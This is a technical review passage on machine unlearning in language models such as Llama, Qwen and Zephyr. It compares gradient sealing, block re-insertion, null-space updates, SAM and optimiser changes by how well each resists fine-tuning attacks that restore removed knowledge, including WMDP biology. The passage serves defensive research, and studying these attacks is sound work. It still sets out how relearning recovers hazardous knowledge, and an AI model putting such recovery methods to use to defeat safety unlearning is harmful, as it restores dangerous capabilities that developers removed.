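A neuron can resist relearning while still holding what it stored. The neuron with $u=-3$ does this, since its stored value is intact and raising $u$ by 5 would bring back an output of 4. The neuron with $v=0$ has lost its stored value but relearns it easily. Gradient sealing is designed to train towards the resistant case.

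One method first fine-tunes a throwaway copy of the model on forbidden text and records which gates in the feed-forward blocks open most. It then trains the original model with the usual forget and retain losses, plus a penalty whenever one of those gates has an input above a negative threshold.

Llama and Qwen models use SiLU activations, whose slope approaches zero for large negative inputs but never stays at exactly zero. The slope is 0.5 at an input of 0, about −0.09 at −2, −0.03 at −5 and −0.0004 at −10. A gate's input must therefore be very negative before the gate is nearly closed. In Qwen3.5-2B, sealing reduced the average size of the slope at the chosen gates by 23% on the attacker's text and 11% on retained text, so the gates remained mostly open.

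A separate experiment suggests that only part of the learning goes through the chosen gates. Li and colleagues attacked the same model while blocking all gradient updates through the 10% of channels in each layer that had changed most in the copy. This reduced the attack's gain by only 24%.

Much of their evaluation concerns facts the model had never learned. They trained models on the TOFU biographies with 20 authors left out, applied each defence, and then taught the models those authors. A good result means the model learns the facts more slowly than a model without the defence would. This goes beyond removal and does not test whether a method erases existing knowledge.

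The protection from sealing also varied widely. On Llama 3.2 1B, the highest extraction strength the attacker reached without ruining the model fell from 50% to 28%. On Qwen3.5-9B, sealing failed, and after five passes the attacker reached 93%, compared with 91% with no defence. The attacker reached 45% when the defender had used the attacker's exact text, but a developer wouldn't know that text in advance.

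On WMDP, where the model already held the knowledge, biology accuracy after 125 attack steps was 34.1% with sealing, 34.8% with RMU and 65.4% without a defence. Fan and colleagues and McKinney and colleagues both restored most of RMU's lost accuracy, so this attack, which used a learning rate of 0.000004, was probably too weak to separate the methods.

### Choosing which weights to train

Suppression in one part of a network can stop the gradient from reaching knowledge stored elsewhere. Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, call the layers that do this "cover layers" and try to work around them. Their method first applies ordinary gradient difference to all the weights, then puts a block of layers from the unlearned model into the original model and freezes everything else.

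The original layers around the block still read out the answer, so the forget loss is high again and the block receives a strong gradient. After another round of gradient difference training, the block goes back into the unlearned model, and the procedure repeats with other blocks.

In the model with a suppressing weight and a memory weight, freezing the surrounding layers corresponds to fixing the suppressing weight at zero. The whole fall in the answer's logit must then come from the memory weight, which passes zero when the answer's probability reaches 0.5 and reaches −4.6 at a probability of 0.01. But the analogy holds only if no suppression can arise inside the block being trained. That block contains its own keys, and lowering their coefficients could hide the answer just as a later layer would.

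Guo and colleagues choose which blocks to train by the size of each block's prediction-loss gradient on the forget set, which they call knowledge density. This measure rises sharply in the last two layers, but they exclude any block containing those layers because they hypothesise that the rise comes from the layers' role in producing output and not from stored knowledge. This fits the image-classifier evidence that large gradients can be a property of the network. But Guo and colleagues still rank the other blocks by gradient size, which could mislead in the same way.

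These results are the most informative about removal because the attack was Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts. The table shows accuracy for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | WMDP, before and after attack | Historical years, before and after | Invented birthdays, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.6 | 63.2 | 99.3 |
| GA | 29.2 → 66.8 | 25.9 → 50.6 | 23.5 → 87.2 |
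| Gradient difference | 30.5 → 62.4 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 64.9 → 80.2 |
| RMU | 29.9 → 64.9 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 36.3 → 88.5 |
| NPO | 35.6 → 58.4 | 26.5 → 67.7 | 71.3 → 78.3 |
| Block re-insertion | 29.2 → 38.8 | 25.9 → 36.0 | 36.9 → 43.9 |

Re-insertion greatly reduced recovery but probably left some knowledge behind. If guessing an invented birthday gives about 25%, as guessing does on WMDP, an accuracy of 43.9% on held-out birthdays must reflect information still in the weights. The advantage over gradient difference was also smaller on Zephyr, where accuracy on WMDP recovered from 23.6% to 42.7% after re-insertion and from 26.8% to 52.2% after gradient difference.

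Another restriction keeps every weight trainable but limits the direction of the update. If the change $\Delta W$ to a weight matrix satisfies $\Delta W\,x=0$ for every retain activation $x$, the update lies in the null space of the retain activations and doesn't change the matrix's output on retain text. The projection methods discussed earlier are a softer version, since they remove only the most common retain directions from the update.

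In a single linear layer, this constraint protects the edit from fine-tuning on retain text. That fine-tuning only adds terms of the form $\delta x^{\top}$ to the weights, where $x$ is the layer's input on retain text, and these terms can't cancel a change that is orthogonal to every $x$. The constraint doesn't slow an attack that fine-tunes on forget text. The squared gradient norm of the logit $w\cdot h$ with respect to $w$ is $\lVert h\rVert^2$ whatever the weights are, so the answers that the attack trains on return as quickly as they would without the constraint. Held-out facts might still be better protected. This argument supports durability only against fine-tuning on retain text, and it doesn't cover several layers at once or address whether the edit removes the knowledge.

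### Does the optimiser or the objective matter more?

Switching between the common forget losses makes little difference under a strong attack. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, NPO, gradient difference and RMU all ended at 63% or 64% after three passes. In Guo and colleagues' WMDP results, GA, gradient difference, RMU and NPO ended between 58% and 67%.

Keeping the loss but changing how training uses it often had larger effects. The table shows how many percentage points of WMDP accuracy each attack restored. The CIR results come from Xiao and colleagues' experiments.

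| Change | Applied to | Attack | Regained without the change | Regained with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | NPO | 20 forget texts, 3 passes | 37 | 15 |
| SAM | NPO | 60 forget texts, 1 pass | 37 | 29 |
| SAM | RMU | 60 forget texts, 1 pass | 30 | 26 |
| Block re-insertion | Gradient difference, Llama | Held-out questions | 32 | 10 |
| Block re-insertion | Gradient difference, Zephyr | Held-out questions | 25 | 19 |
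| CIR | MLP Breaking | Held-out questions | 29 | 17 |

The rows use different models, subjects and attacks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They show that each method's benefit depends heavily on the model, the starting loss or the strength of the attack.

The objective can still matter when it changes more than the penalty on output probabilities. With the same CIR projection, accuracy after the attack was 37% for MLP Breaking and 51% for RMU. *Unlearning That Lasts* also reports resistance from a new loss in its longer run. The evidence suggests that the choice of weights and directions matters more than the choice among GA, gradient difference and NPO, but not that it matters more than every possible objective.

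Changing only the optimiser has the weakest support. Zeroth-order updates helped with several losses and datasets, which suggests a real effect, but Lang and colleagues also changed the number of steps and the learning rate. Sign-based updates, which come closer to changing only the optimiser, rarely resisted relearning better than Adam.

None of these experiments shows removal. SAM slows relearning, and the zeroth-order updates apparently do too. Sealing and MUDMAN are designed to make relearning difficult whether or not the knowledge remains. Block re-insertion comes closest to showing removal, because the model was tested on facts that weren't used in the relearning attack, but it still recovered some of them.

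Damage to other abilities also complicates the comparison. Fan and colleagues' NPO models scored 42% to 44% on MMLU with or without SAM, compared with 57% for RMU, so the most resistant models in that study had also lost the most general knowledge. MUDMAN's limit of one point of MMLU loss makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it has been applied only to models of at most 1 billion parameters.
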